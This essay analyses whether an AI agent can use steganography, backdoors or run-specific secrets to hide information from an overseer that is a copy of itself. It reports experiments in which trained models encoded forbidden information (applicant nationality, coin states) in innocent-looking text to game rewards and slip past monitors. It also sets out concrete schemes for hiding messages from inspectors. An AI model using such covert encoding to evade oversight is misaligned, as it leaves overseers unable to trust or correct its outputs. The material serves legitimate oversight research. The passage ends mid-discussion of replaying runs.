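# Whether an AI agent can hide things cryptographically from an overseer that is a copy of itself

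## Hiding from an inspector without the key, and overseers that are copies of the agent

An AI agent acts on someone's behalf by writing code, answering mail or running experiments. An overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, judges the agent's outputs and decides which to accept. People read slowly, so developers give much of this judging to a second AI model. This can be another instance of the agent's own model, prompted to check instead of act. Such a copy overseer has the same weights as the agent. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

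Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to hide a message in innocent-looking traffic so that no feasible inspection reveals it. More recently, they have learned to hide rules inside neural networks in the same way. An agent with these techniques could in principle pass any check that an outsider runs. But the proofs assume that the inspector lacks some secret, and a copy of the agent seems to have that secret. If so, an agent cannot hide anything from its copy cryptographically, and the remaining concern is whether the copy will report what it finds.

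### The warden and the key

In 1983 the mathematician Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter. Ordinary encryption doesn't help them, because a page of ciphertext would reveal that they were plotting something even if nobody could read it. They have to hide the existence of the secret message, which is what separates steganography from the rest of cryptography. The prisoners' problem is still the usual starting point. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) begins with it and then defines a steganographic scheme as three algorithms: one generates a key that Alice and Bob share, one embeds a message in a text, and one extracts it.

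According to Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Simmons was thinking of sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to transmit the number of missiles, for example, but not their location, so the host country needed to read everything they sent. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained how a sensor could still send hidden information. Suppose that every message has two valid ciphertexts, and that both decrypt to the same message under the host's key. The host decrypts what the sensor sends, finds the expected report and lets it through. The receiver knows which of two secret encryption keys produces which ciphertext, and reads one extra bit from which one the sensor sent.

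The host can know all about this trick and still miss the bit. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because a method with many users leaks sooner or later, and replacing a method is much harder than changing a key. Anderson applies the principle to steganography, where the warden knows the mechanism and security must "rely solely on a secret key". *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) likewise assumes that the warden knows everything except that key. An AI overseer that has read the whole literature on steganography and has the embedding program's source code would therefore, like Simmons's host, still lack the key it needs to look for hidden data.

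### What "undetectable" means

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines security as a game, which makes the claim that nobody could find a hidden message precise enough to prove. The warden first collects as many samples of innocent traffic as desired, then gets access to a box and may feed it secret messages of the warden's choosing. The box either hides those messages in traffic or discards them and emits innocent traffic of the same length. The warden then outputs a single bit, a guess about which box it is. The warden's score is how much the probability of outputting 1 differs between the two boxes. A warden who always guesses that the box is hiding messages catches every hidden message but scores zero, because the guess is the same for the innocent box.

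The general definition has the same shape. Let D be any efficient test, meaning a program, possibly one that flips coins, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a number n. This n, the security parameter, sets the strength of the scheme and is roughly the length of the key. The test looks at one object and accepts or rejects it. Its success is

gap(D) = | Pr[D accepts the honest version] − Pr[D accepts the version with something hidden] |

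and the hidden thing is undetectable if this gap is negligible for every efficient D. "Negligible" is a technical word here: the gap must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a pair of examples that fix the idea. A gap of 1/2^n is negligible, while a gap of 1/n^10 is not. The line falls there because a tester can repeat a weak test on many samples and add up the evidence. A gap of 1/n^10 yields to a polynomial number of repetitions, and a gap of 1/2^n would take exponentially many.

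*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a particular input appears. The honest version is a network produced by an ordinary training algorithm, and the other is produced by a dishonest trainer. In the stronger, white-box form of the definition, the test must fail to distinguish the two versions even when it receives the network's complete description, including its weights.

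In the definition, the dishonest trainer's algorithm outputs a network and a "backdoor key", and D receives only the network. In the game of Hopper and colleagues, the box draws its key at random and does not reveal it. The theorems therefore apply only to inspectors who don't have the key, so it makes little sense to call a text or a network undetectable without saying to whom.

Even against an inspector without the key, the guarantee has conditions. Most of these proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and such assumptions can fail quickly. Simmons built one subliminal channel on a signature scheme that J. M. Pollard broke within a week of the talk, according to a postscript to the paper. The prisoners also need to know well what innocent traffic looks like. Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect source of innocent samples, but warn that a human source may not supply one and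 that a real warden would exploit this. Anderson warns that the warden's model of normal text "might be better than" the prisoners' own.

### Forty synonyms

A small example shows how much depends on the key. Suppose a letter has 40 places where either of two synonyms fits equally well, such as "large" or "big", or "begin" or "start". An innocent writer picks between them as if by tossing a fair coin. Alice wants to send Bob the word SEVEN, the hour of the escape. The standard computer encoding uses eight bits per character, so the word takes 40 bits, one for each place.

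If Alice wrote those bits straight into the synonyms, the warden, who knows the method, could read them. Alice and Bob therefore share a key of 40 random bits, which Alice uses to mask the word. She flips each message bit where the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the key bit is 0. The letter S is 01010011. If the first eight key bits are 11001010, the masked bits are 10011001, so Alice uses the second synonym at the first, fourth, fifth and eighth places and the first synonym at the other four.

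The warden now has 40 choices to examine. Each key bit was a fair coin toss, so each masked bit is too, whatever the message. A warden who counts second synonyms expects about 20, give or take three, whether the letter is innocent or Alice's. The two kinds of letter have exactly the same distribution, so no other statistic can distinguish them either, and the gap is exactly zero for every D without the key. Trying all 2^40 keys doesn't help. SEVEN would appear under one of them, but every other five-letter word would also appear under a key of its own, and an innocent letter would produce the same list.

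An inspector with the key can unmask the 40 choices and accept the letter if they spell SEVEN. This test always accepts Alice's letter. It accepts an innocent letter only if 40 coin tosses happen to produce the one right pattern, which has a chance of 1 in 2^40, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Even an inspector who doesn't know which word to expect, and accepts any of ten thousand English words, has a false alarm only about once in 110 million innocent letters. Having the key therefore raises the gap from zero to very nearly one for the same letter and the same method of hiding.

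In this example the warden fails even with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) distinguishes this case, called perfect security, from security against efficient tests only. Perfect security requires a fresh key bit for every hidden bit. Suppose Alice reuses her 40 key bits to hide a second word. All capital letters begin with the same three bits in the standard encoding, so the two letters she sends would agree at 15 particular places. Coin tosses would do that only once in 32,768 tries, so the warden could notice the reuse without the key.

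Prisoners who share a short key can send long hidden messages by using a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The main construction in Hopper and colleagues works this way. To send each bit, Alice draws a natural continuation of her letter and applies the keyed function to it, which gives 0 or 1. If the result is the bit she wants, she keeps the passage. Otherwise, she draws another. Anderson imagines the same procedure as a program that beeps whenever a sentence carries the wrong bit, about every other sentence, so that the writer rephrases it. The proof shows that anyone who could detect these letters with some advantage over guessing could use the same method to distinguish the keyed function from a truly random one with the same advantage, which by assumption no efficient procedure can do.

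People do not choose between "is able to" and "can" by tossing coins, as in the example, and a writer who starts to do so changes the word statistics. Language models fit the mathematics better because they draw each word from a list of explicit probabilities. Almost every word therefore offers a choice of the required kind, and the sender can know the exact odds.

### An overseer on the same weights

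*Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Schroeder de Witt, 2023) retells the prisoners' problem with AI agents as the prisoners and an overseer as the warden. Several agents work on a joint task and talk openly while the overseer monitors the conversation, and they may gain from sharing something the overseer would forbid. As in the original problem, the prisoners have a key because they knew each other before their arrest, when the warden was not present. This matters here because an overseer that is a copy of an agent shares that agent's past, at least as far as that past is in the weights.

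The best-known reasons for expecting such an overseer to succeed come from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). In 2016 he considered agents that learn from an overseer's ratings. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, gives a condition for this kind of training to go well. Let U(y) be how good an action y really is by the overseer's own standards, and B(y) the rating the overseer gives it. If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the agent itself could make, then an agent that seeks high ratings will also seek actions that are really good, as far as it can tell. Christiano argued that an overseer that knows what the agent knows meets this condition, because two reasoners of equal ability with the same information should arrive at the same estimate.

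In a hypothetical example, an agent can write one of two reports. The first is clean and worth 5. The second appears to be worth 6, but it carries a hidden message that will do harm, so its true worth is −20. An overseer without the key scores the reports 5 and 6, which trains the agent to hide messages. An overseer with the agent's knowledge scores them 5 and −20.

An overseer without this knowledge cannot make up for it by being cleverer than the agent. An overseer of any practical speed fails the keyless test, and in the synonym example, even one of unlimited speed fails. A copy has the knowledge in the agent's weights, but as Arbital points out, the agent "may think thoughts" while choosing its output that the overseer does not.

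Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tried to define "knows everything the agent knows" precisely. The definition involves a computation C, a question-answering system A, and an observer who learns what both believe about some quantity. If A's estimate is 0.9 and C's is 0.2, the observer should expect something near 0.9. A dominates C if the observer sides with A in this way on every quantity, whatever other reasonably simple facts the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. In the discussion below the post, Christiano gives the example of C proposing a computer design with a backdoor. If A dominates C and the backdoor would actually work, then A knows about it. C might still get lucky with an assumption that A considers silly, but nobody has grounds to expect that.

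The post's possible overseers include debaters that "share weights and activations" with the network throughout its training, which is more than a copy overseer gets. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an output. They belong to the run state, the part of a model's situation that is specific to one run, along with its prompt, reasoning and random draws. Christiano thought that no practical version of even this more generous arrangement would suffice without further mechanisms. The post also attributes beliefs to A by asking it, which Christiano notes does not work on someone who answers dishonestly.

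By 2021 the argument had become broader: a malicious AI may fool a fixed rule for scoring behaviour, but it cannot outsmart an overseer who knows everything it knows. Christiano's test case was gradient hacking, in which a model understands how training adjusts its weights and behaves in ways that steer the adjustment. Christiano argued that this needs no special defence, because a model can only steer its training if it knows what different scores would do to it. An overseer with the same knowledge can see this too, and can set the score so that the steering fails. Applied to cryptography, this reasoning would mean that as an agent gets better at hiding things, its copy gets equally better at finding them, without anyone designing a better detector.

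Christiano presented the argument as conditional. It assumes a question-answering system that reflects everything the model knows, and building one is most of the problem. In late 2022 he sketched an arrangement in which the planner and supervisor are two outputs of a single network and see all the same data. The remaining worry was that the network might use some of its knowledge to plan, while the supervising output failed to use that knowledge to answer questions.

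### The argument in premises, and four questions about it

Put together with the definition of undetectability, Christiano's reasoning gives a short argument about copies:

1. Cryptographic hiding works only against an inspector who lacks the key.
2. An agent that hides something cryptographically holds the key it uses.
3. A copy of the agent holds whatever the agent holds.
4. So an agent cannot hide anything cryptographically from its copy, and only the copy's honesty remains in doubt.

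The first premise is sound. It restates the condition under which the proofs hold, and the forty synonyms show how completely a scheme can fail when that condition isn't met.

The second premise holds for the key Alice and Bob share, but the key that hides a message need not be the key that reveals it. Anderson showed how Alice can write secretly to Bob without sharing a secret with him, provided she has his public key, the half of a key pair that anyone may see. She encrypts her message under that key, which yields bits that look random. If she can change one bit in every hundred of her letter without anyone noticing, she can set the parity of each hundred-bit block (whether it has an odd or even number of ones) to carry one encrypted bit. The warden can compute the same parities but learns nothing, because innocent letters also give random-looking parities. Bob finds the message by trying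 his private key on everything that arrives. Alice uses only the public key, which does not help anyone detect the message. Backdoors can have a similar asymmetry, since the signature-based kind in Goldwasser and colleagues puts only a public checking key into the network.

The third premise is true of the weights by definition, but whether it is true of "whatever the agent holds" depends on how much of that is in the weights. The conclusion goes further by treating a lie as the only thing that could keep a copy from reporting what it holds.

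Whether the argument succeeds in a particular case therefore depends on four questions.

The secret may be in the weights, in the state of a single run, or outside the model, held by whoever trained it or by the person due to receive the message.

An overseer with the same weights as the agent has everything stored in those weights, including any key. It has the agent's prompt, reasoning and random draws only if someone provides them, so it may lack a key that depends on them.

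A network may act on a secret in its weights without being able to state it or apply it when asked, much as people follow grammar rules they could not write down. Getting a model to state or use what its weights contain is called elicitation. If the key cannot be elicited from an overseer that is a copy of the agent, the overseer is no better placed than an inspector without the key, even though its weights contain the key.

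An overseer that is a copy of the agent might not state what the agent hid. The same training produced both, so the copy may share whatever aims led the agent to hide it.

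## A code learned in training and read back by the same model

The argument about copies is strongest when nobody gives the agent a key and it must read what it hid itself. Training must then have put both the ability to hide the information and the ability to read it into the weights, which the copy shares. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a case like this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want.

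### Welsh and English applicants

The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged invented loan applications. Each listed the applicant's age, income, expenses, gender, education, occupation and nationality. The researchers set the correct answer to "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if it didn't, then reversed the answer for a random 30% of applications. They then made every applicant whose final answer was "accept" Welsh and the rest English. As a result, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

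In the first step, the agent wrote a summary of the relevant facts in the application. In the second, it saw only that summary and replied "accept" or "reject". It gained 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 point for a wrong one. An overseer read everything the agent wrote in the first step and deducted up to 1 point if the summary discussed nationality or hinted at it. An agent that ignores nationality can do no better than follow the cash flow, which earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average. An average score much above 0.4 means that the summaries are passing information about nationality to the second step.

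The overseer was also Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with the weights the agent had before this training. It lacked what the agent then learned, so it was closely related to the agent but not a copy of it.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that lead to high rewards more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so a summary gets credit for the decision it leads to. Agents trained this way scored far above 0.4, while the overseer's penalties came to less than 0.002 points. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") uses the same rewards but trains each step only on its own reward. The summary step learns from the overseer's rating and the decision step from the decision's reward, so the agent gains nothing by encoding nationality in a summary. MONA agents scored about 0.4.

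To check that nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. An agent that relies on cash flow would still earn 0.4, while the reward of one that relies only on nationality would drop from 1 to −1, because every decision would be wrong. The ordinarily trained agents' reward fell sharply, and the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

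The agents had encoded nationality in the tone of the summaries. One application came from a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" in the version where she was Welsh, but very little disposable income in the version where she was English. Late in training, unfavourable summaries also emphasised missing information, such as a credit history. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the experiment, Farquhar said that even a person reviewing the summaries would find the difference hard to detect without seeing them side by side.

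The agent seems not to have learned this to escape the penalty. In one experiment the researchers reversed the sign of the overseer's rating by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended to avoid the subject before training began, and that this limited what it tried. A learned code can therefore arise without any pressure from an overseer to hide something.

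### What a copy can do with a summary

The same set of weights writes and reads these summaries, so it contains the means of decoding them, and a developer can use it directly. A copy given the summary and the prompt for the second step will output "accept" or "reject". Since the right answer always coincides with nationality in this data, that output is also a guess at the applicant's nationality. An average reward of r means that a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the decisions are right. A copy of an agent with an average reward of 0.9 would thus identify the applicant's nationality from 95% of the agent's summaries, compared with 70% for a reader who had only the cash flow.

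The developer runs the copy in the role it was trained for and observes the result, so this method doesn't depend on the copy being honest or able to describe what it is doing. But the developer has to know what to look for. A reply of "accept" reveals nationality only to someone who already suspects that the summaries encode nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how much reading the summaries depended on the trained weights. They gave the agents' summaries to an untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the loan decisions. With summaries from early in training, the untrained model did nearly as well as the agent, since a favourable tone makes almost any reader more likely to accept. The gap later widened, and by the end of training the untrained model earned only about half as much as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the writing and reading steps had begun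 to coordinate, which helped the agent decode its summaries and made them less useful to the untrained model.

That conclusion needs some care, because the MONA agents had a similar lead over the untrained reader and hid nothing. Their training had taught them to make better decisions from a neutral summary. The untrained reader could also partly read the ordinarily trained agents' code. If those agents earned close to the maximum of 1, the untrained reader's score of half that corresponds to three right decisions in four, slightly more than cash flow alone allows. So the copy probably read the code better than the untrained reader, but much of the message was still in a form that other readers would respond to.

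### Responding to a code without being able to report it

The untrained Gemini was both overseer and reader in this experiment, with identical weights in each role. As overseer, it looked for references to nationality in the summaries and found almost none. But the tone of the summaries depended on nationality and shifted the decisions Gemini made as reader, so the model responded to a signal it had failed to report.

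A gloomy summary makes a loan look risky, but nothing in the summary connects the gloom with being English. The trained agent's weights do contain that connection, since they produce the gloom when the application says "English". The agent still may not be able to state the rule, because training rewarded it for writing and reading such summaries and never for describing how it did so.

Farquhar and colleagues do not report asking the trained agent to explain its code or to find nationality in its own summaries. Their evidence consists of scores, the swapped nationalities and their reading of transcripts. The loan experiment therefore shows that the copy has the secret and can apply it in the second step, but nobody has shown whether the copy could tell an overseer about it.

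A simpler version of the experiment comes somewhat closer to the question. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model from the Qwen family to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. The model wrote its reasoning and recommendation in a single response, with the application in view throughout and no overseer. After training, about 99.5% of its recommendations on 2,000 new applications followed nationality, but the model never cited nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 44% of responses, hardly more than before training, and mostly where the model was repeating the applicant's details. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, the model's reasoning treated a $1,090 deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

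The researchers then kept the written reasoning fixed, changed the nationality in the application and had the model decide again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, or 75% when they let the model add to the reasoning before deciding. The model was mostly basing its decision on its own slanted text, even though the application now gave a different nationality from the one that had caused the slant. A commenter on the post objected that the model may have settled on an answer before writing anything and used the reasoning only to store it. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the point here, because the model still writes the stored answer and later reads it without explaining it.

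All this concerns what a model writes unprompted while it works. A model could correctly answer a direct question about the rule even if its reasoning never mentions it.

### Substitutes for forbidden words

Other experiments have penalised particular words in a model's reasoning to see what replaces them. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025), the overseer was a list of forbidden words. In one task, a small Qwen model had to track a coin through a series of flips and lost points for writing "heads" or "tails". In the successful run, it used one letter for each side and still answered 98% of the questions correctly.

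To test whether the model was using those letters, the researchers started its reasoning with one fixed letter, regardless of the coin flip. Accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they supplied the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%, so the model was reading its own code as it reasoned. It learned the code in only one of the three final runs, even after extensive tuning.

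In a second task, the researchers asked a somewhat larger model what the characters in a story knew or believed, and penalised it for using certain names. The model replaced many of them with initials, nicknames or general nouns. It did the same for names it had not seen in training, so it had learned a habit of replacing names, not just a fixed set of substitutes. In a third task, on multiplication, the model switched to another way of writing the operation each time the researchers added to the list of penalised strings.

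Most of these codes were simple substitutions that people could recognise, and the researchers sorted the disguised names into types by hand. Some names, however, were nonsense syllables, and others followed no obvious pattern. A list of words is also about the weakest overseer, since it misses every synonym. Skaf and colleagues point out that a more powerful overseer may see reasoning that escapes another. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) go further and describe the reasoning in these experiments as still legible.

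Schulz and colleagues tried to teach models to carry out a hidden calculation inside text that appears to be about something else. They compared this with two easier skills, hiding a ready-made message in ordinary text and calculating openly in an illegible code. In one set of runs, a Qwen model invented its own code. The same model then tried to decode the result in a fresh context, with only the text and a description of the code. It recovered 99% of the values in hidden messages and 98% in openly coded calculations. For hidden calculations it recovered between 54% and 59%, when guessing would give 50%. The problem seems to have been in writing the hidden calculations. In related runs with a code supplied by the researchers, the model got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards.

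The fresh context makes this decoder much like a copy overseer, and it read the two easier kinds of code almost perfectly. But it had help an overseer would normally lack, because it received a description of the code and the training rewarded codes it could decode. We can't tell from the results whether it would have noticed a hidden message without the description. A different model, which judged how suspicious the texts were without knowing the code, soon found hardly anything odd in the hidden messages. Schulz and colleagues say an overseer with a description of their own formatting codes could decode them directly.

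They found, however, that when the visible task called for many arbitrary choices, models did learn to calculate covertly, and a larger Qwen model did so even when only the final answer earned a reward. Nobody has yet observed this in a production model, but the result is still a reason not to assume that learned codes will remain as crude as initials and nicknames.

### A key or an unfamiliar convention

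Kerckhoffs's principle assumes a key that is separate from the method. Learned codes like those in these experiments have no such key. Once an overseer knows that gloomy summaries mean English applicants, it needs no other information to decode later summaries. The code is like the slang of a trade, which outsiders can understand once they have heard enough of it.

The practical difference is how much an outsider can learn from examples. Samples don't help the warden against the keyed scheme of Hopper and colleagues, because the function's outputs on old passages give no usable information about its output on a new one. But a single example breaks the coin code. The problem states which side the coin starts on and whether the first flip changes it, so anyone who has the problem can work out what the first letter means.

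The loan code would take more examples, but probably not very many. Suppose a remark about thin margins appears in 80% of summaries for English applicants and 30% of those for Welsh ones. In 50 summaries of each kind, an overseer would expect to find the remark about 40 times for English applicants and 15 times for Welsh ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than ten. A test based on this one remark has a gap of 0.5 between the two groups, and running it requires no access to the weights. The developer can also produce examples easily by taking any application, swapping the nationality and having the agent summarise both versions.

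Another reason to think an outsider could learn the code is that the agent's own reading step learned it in much the same way as an outsider would. It received summaries, made decisions and was adjusted according to whether they were right. Another model could train on the same summaries and answers, but the agent's writing would not have adapted to that model's reading during training, as it did to the agent's own. The outsider might also have to start again for each new agent, since the model in the coin task arrived at different pairs of letters in different runs. Farquhar and colleagues tested an untrained reader but not an outsider who had studied examples, so the number of examples an outsider would need is unknown.

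A model's weights could store a real key, since a neural network can compute a keyed function like any other, but reinforcement learning alone seems unlikely to produce one. It improves a code gradually, so a half-formed code must already earn some extra reward, as a slightly gloomier summary does. With a typical modern cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit decodes to nonsense, so a model with an almost correct key would earn no more reward than one with a completely wrong key.

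A copy of the agent can read summaries written in codes like these from the start, while an outsider has to study them first. The copy's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less time and fewer examples. If the agent used a true key, having its weights would matter far more, provided that the key was in them.

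## A secret created during a single run

An agent can draw a random string halfway through a task, use it once as a key that is not in its weights, and then discard it. A copy overseer that starts afterwards has the agent's weights but no record of the string.

### Easy to produce, hard to check

Arbital's entry on informed oversight has several examples of work that is easier to produce than to check. In one, the agent hands in part of a solution to a Sudoku that has many solutions, and the part is good if it fits at least one of them. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands in a corner of its grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will disagree with that corner even if the corner is correct.

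In another, the agent makes pictures of cats, and a picture is good only if it contains no hidden message. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a version in which the agent encrypts a message with a third party's public key, as in Anderson's public-key scheme. It puts the result in the picture's lowest-order bits, which barely affect how the picture looks and would be random if there were no message. Without the private key, the overseer can't tell the two kinds of picture apart, so it has to give them the same score. Training then either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward pictures without them.

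The clearest example uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Arbital suggests SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. The agent is asked to hand in a random string. Instead, it draws a random string x, puts three ones in front of it, and applies the function to get O(111x). It hands in that output and discards x.

Suppose x is 128 bits long. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings have the form O(111x), so an honest random string has that form with probability at most 1 in 2^128. Anyone with x can therefore prove what the agent did by computing O once. Without x, the only known approach is to try one value after another. At a trillion values a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years.

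A copy that sees only the string has to do the same search. The agent got x from a random number generator, not from its weights, so an honest copy can only answer that it doesn't know x. Asking better questions or training the copy to be more honest would not change that answer. Once x is no longer in the agent's context, the agent can't answer either. The third premise of the argument about copies, that a copy holds whatever the agent holds, is therefore false here, even though neither the agent nor the copy has lied.

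Christiano argued in 2016 that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect because an agent learns things while working that its judge does not. Taylor et al. illustrate this with a system that is supposed to write original novels but plagiarises one, rewriting it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the plagiarism, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare with the new one. Whether a copy of the agent would be a better judge depends on where the agent found the book. If the agent reproduced it from training, the copy's weights contain it too, and the copy may recognise it. If the agent found the book online during the task, the copy has no advantage over any other reader.

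Christiano suggested that the agent submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books that a novel draws on. This works well for the Sudoku, where an agent with a good answer gains by showing the full solution. But nobody can give a short proof that a string or a picture is innocent, as someone noted in a comment below the Arbital entry. Only guilt has a short proof, and an agent that has that proof gains nothing by showing it. Rewarding a second copy for finding faults doesn't help, because the second copy lacks x too.

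### A secret prompt

In some schemes, a language model hides the message, and the receiver needs the same weights to decode it. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes one called Calgacus. At each point in a text, a language model can rank every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from most to least likely. Norelli and Bronstein hide a political attack that begins "The current government has repeatedly failed". With no prompt, the model ranks these six words 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt about roasting boar with mint sauce and, at each step after this prompt, picks the token with the next rank in that list. This produces a rambling recipe that begins "How lovely served with sweet roasted".

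Ghantous and Mantzaris (2026), in *CARTS*, analyse the scheme formally. Let ranks(c, t) be the list of ranks that the tokens of text t have after context c, and let write(c, r) be the text that results from following the list r after context c. With k as the secret prompt and ∅ as no prompt, hiding and decoding are

recipe = write(k, ranks(∅, message))

message = write(∅, ranks(k, recipe))

A copy can compute both functions because the weights determine them, but it also needs k. A different prompt produces a different list of ranks, and so a different message. With the right prompt, Ghantous and Mantzaris recovered the original text in every case they tested.

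Guessing the prompt is hard. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A sensible English prompt about cooking would be easier to guess than a random one. Norelli and Bronstein don't say how much easier, but they note that adding a random string to the prompt would make the search impractical. Even a copy that tried the right prompt might not realise it, because wrong prompts can also produce plausible messages.

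The copy might still notice that the text is odd. After a sentence about Britain's invasion by "Gaius Julius", the model Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. A Calgacus text continues with "Caesar" only if the next rank on its list is 1, which is true about 40% of the time. Such texts therefore miss nearly certain words too often. Norelli and Bronstein found them generally less probable than the messages they hide, though still within the range of real Reddit posts. So an overseer without the prompt may be able to suspect a hidden message even though it can't read it. Calgacus has no proof of undetectability, unlike the scheme of Hopper and colleagues.

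### A secret seed

Language models usually pick tokens at random, and this randomness can carry a message too. The software uses a pseudorandom number generator, whose entire output follows from a starting number called the seed. Each token is assigned an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, and the generator's next number selects the token whose interval it falls in. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-bit message as the seed. The resulting text is an ordinary sample from the model. The receiver recovers the message by checking which of the 4.3 billion possible seeds would have produced the text.

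With the prompt, the receiver can compute the intervals exactly, and Mächtle and colleagues recovered 84.5% of the seeds. Without it, they ran the model on an empty prompt to get approximate intervals, which covered 68% of the true ones on average. That is enough if the text is long. If each approximate interval took up half of the range, a wrong seed would generate numbers that fall in about 300 of the 600 intervals in a 600-token text by chance, and the best of 4.3 billion wrong seeds would do so for about 376. The true seed would do so for about 408, so the search would find it. In a 100-token text, the true seed would score about 68 and the best wrong one about 81, so the search would fail.

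In the experiments, accuracy in recovering the seed was near zero at 100 tokens and reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens for most combinations of model and subject. These tests used a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied. At a very low temperature recovery failed completely, because the model then almost always picks the most likely token and almost any seed gives the same text. Recovery also failed on computer code from two of the six models.

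Mächtle and colleagues conclude that keeping the prompt secret does not protect the seed. A copy overseer could therefore often find the seed without the agent's prompt, but only because a 32-bit seed has few enough possible values to search. A 128-bit seed would be as safe from this search as x was. Finding the seed also doesn't reveal whether there is a message, because every innocent text has a seed too, and if the sender encrypts the message first, the seed looks like any other random number.

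This result doesn't break Calgacus. The seed search combines weak evidence from hundreds of tokens and can succeed despite many misses. In Calgacus, each token carries its own piece of the message, so an approximate rank gives a wrong word, which changes the context for every later word.

Both schemes also require control over how the software picks tokens. An agent doesn't normally have that control over its own output, but an agent with access to a computer could run either scheme on another model.

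### Giving the copy the whole run

The obvious remedy is to show the overseer how the agent arrived at its output. Arbital objects that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the agent's mind works. That should be easier for a copy of the agent.

A complete record of a language model's run also needs only the model's weights and the tokens. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chat assistant could keep a secret number during a guessing game. The weights don't change during a conversation. The activations stored for earlier tokens follow entirely from the weights and those tokens, and randomness enters only through the choice of each token. If the model picks a number without writing it anywhere, the choice leaves no trace. In each of five games, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen a number and then gave contradictory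 answers.

The weights and the full sequence of tokens therefore fix the model's state, provided the sequence includes the prompt, the private reasoning and all exchanges with tools. A copy given all this is in the same position as the agent was. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use this to question an agent about a secret word. They split the conversation into branches, ask for the word in one, and ask about other possible words in the rest. An agent can stick to one secret word if it retains its private reasoning, but not if it sees only the public conversation.

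With such a record, a copy can check most of the examples. It sees x, or at least the command that told a program to draw x and apply O, which is sufficient evidence. For the cat picture, it sees the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it, so it can repeat the encryption and compare the bits without the private key. It also sees the prompt about roast boar and can decode the recipe.

The seed is an exception, since a copy that sees it still can't tell whether it is a random number or an encrypted message. The developer can solve this by choosing the seed. Arbital mentions a similar idea, rewarding the agent for generating the random string in a provably random way, but expresses doubt that this extends to very different problems. Most of an agent's decisions should not be random.

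Activations matter mainly when part of the record is missing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all possible weights, different prompts produce different activations. The paper's algorithm recovers a prompt token by token, by testing which token reproduces the next set of recorded activations. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. So withholding a secret prompt like the one in Calgacus may achieve little if the overseer has the weights and a full set of activations.

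The same fact makes the remedy a privacy risk. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats stored activations as equivalent to a copy of the user's input, so an archive of them needs the same protection as the conversations themselves. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that keeping private reasoning takes up about ten times as much context as keeping a compact written memory, and that many services discard the reasoning after each turn.

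### Replaying the run

The record also has to be accurate. An overseer can check it by running the model again with the same prompt and seed, but this rarely gives exactly the same text, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

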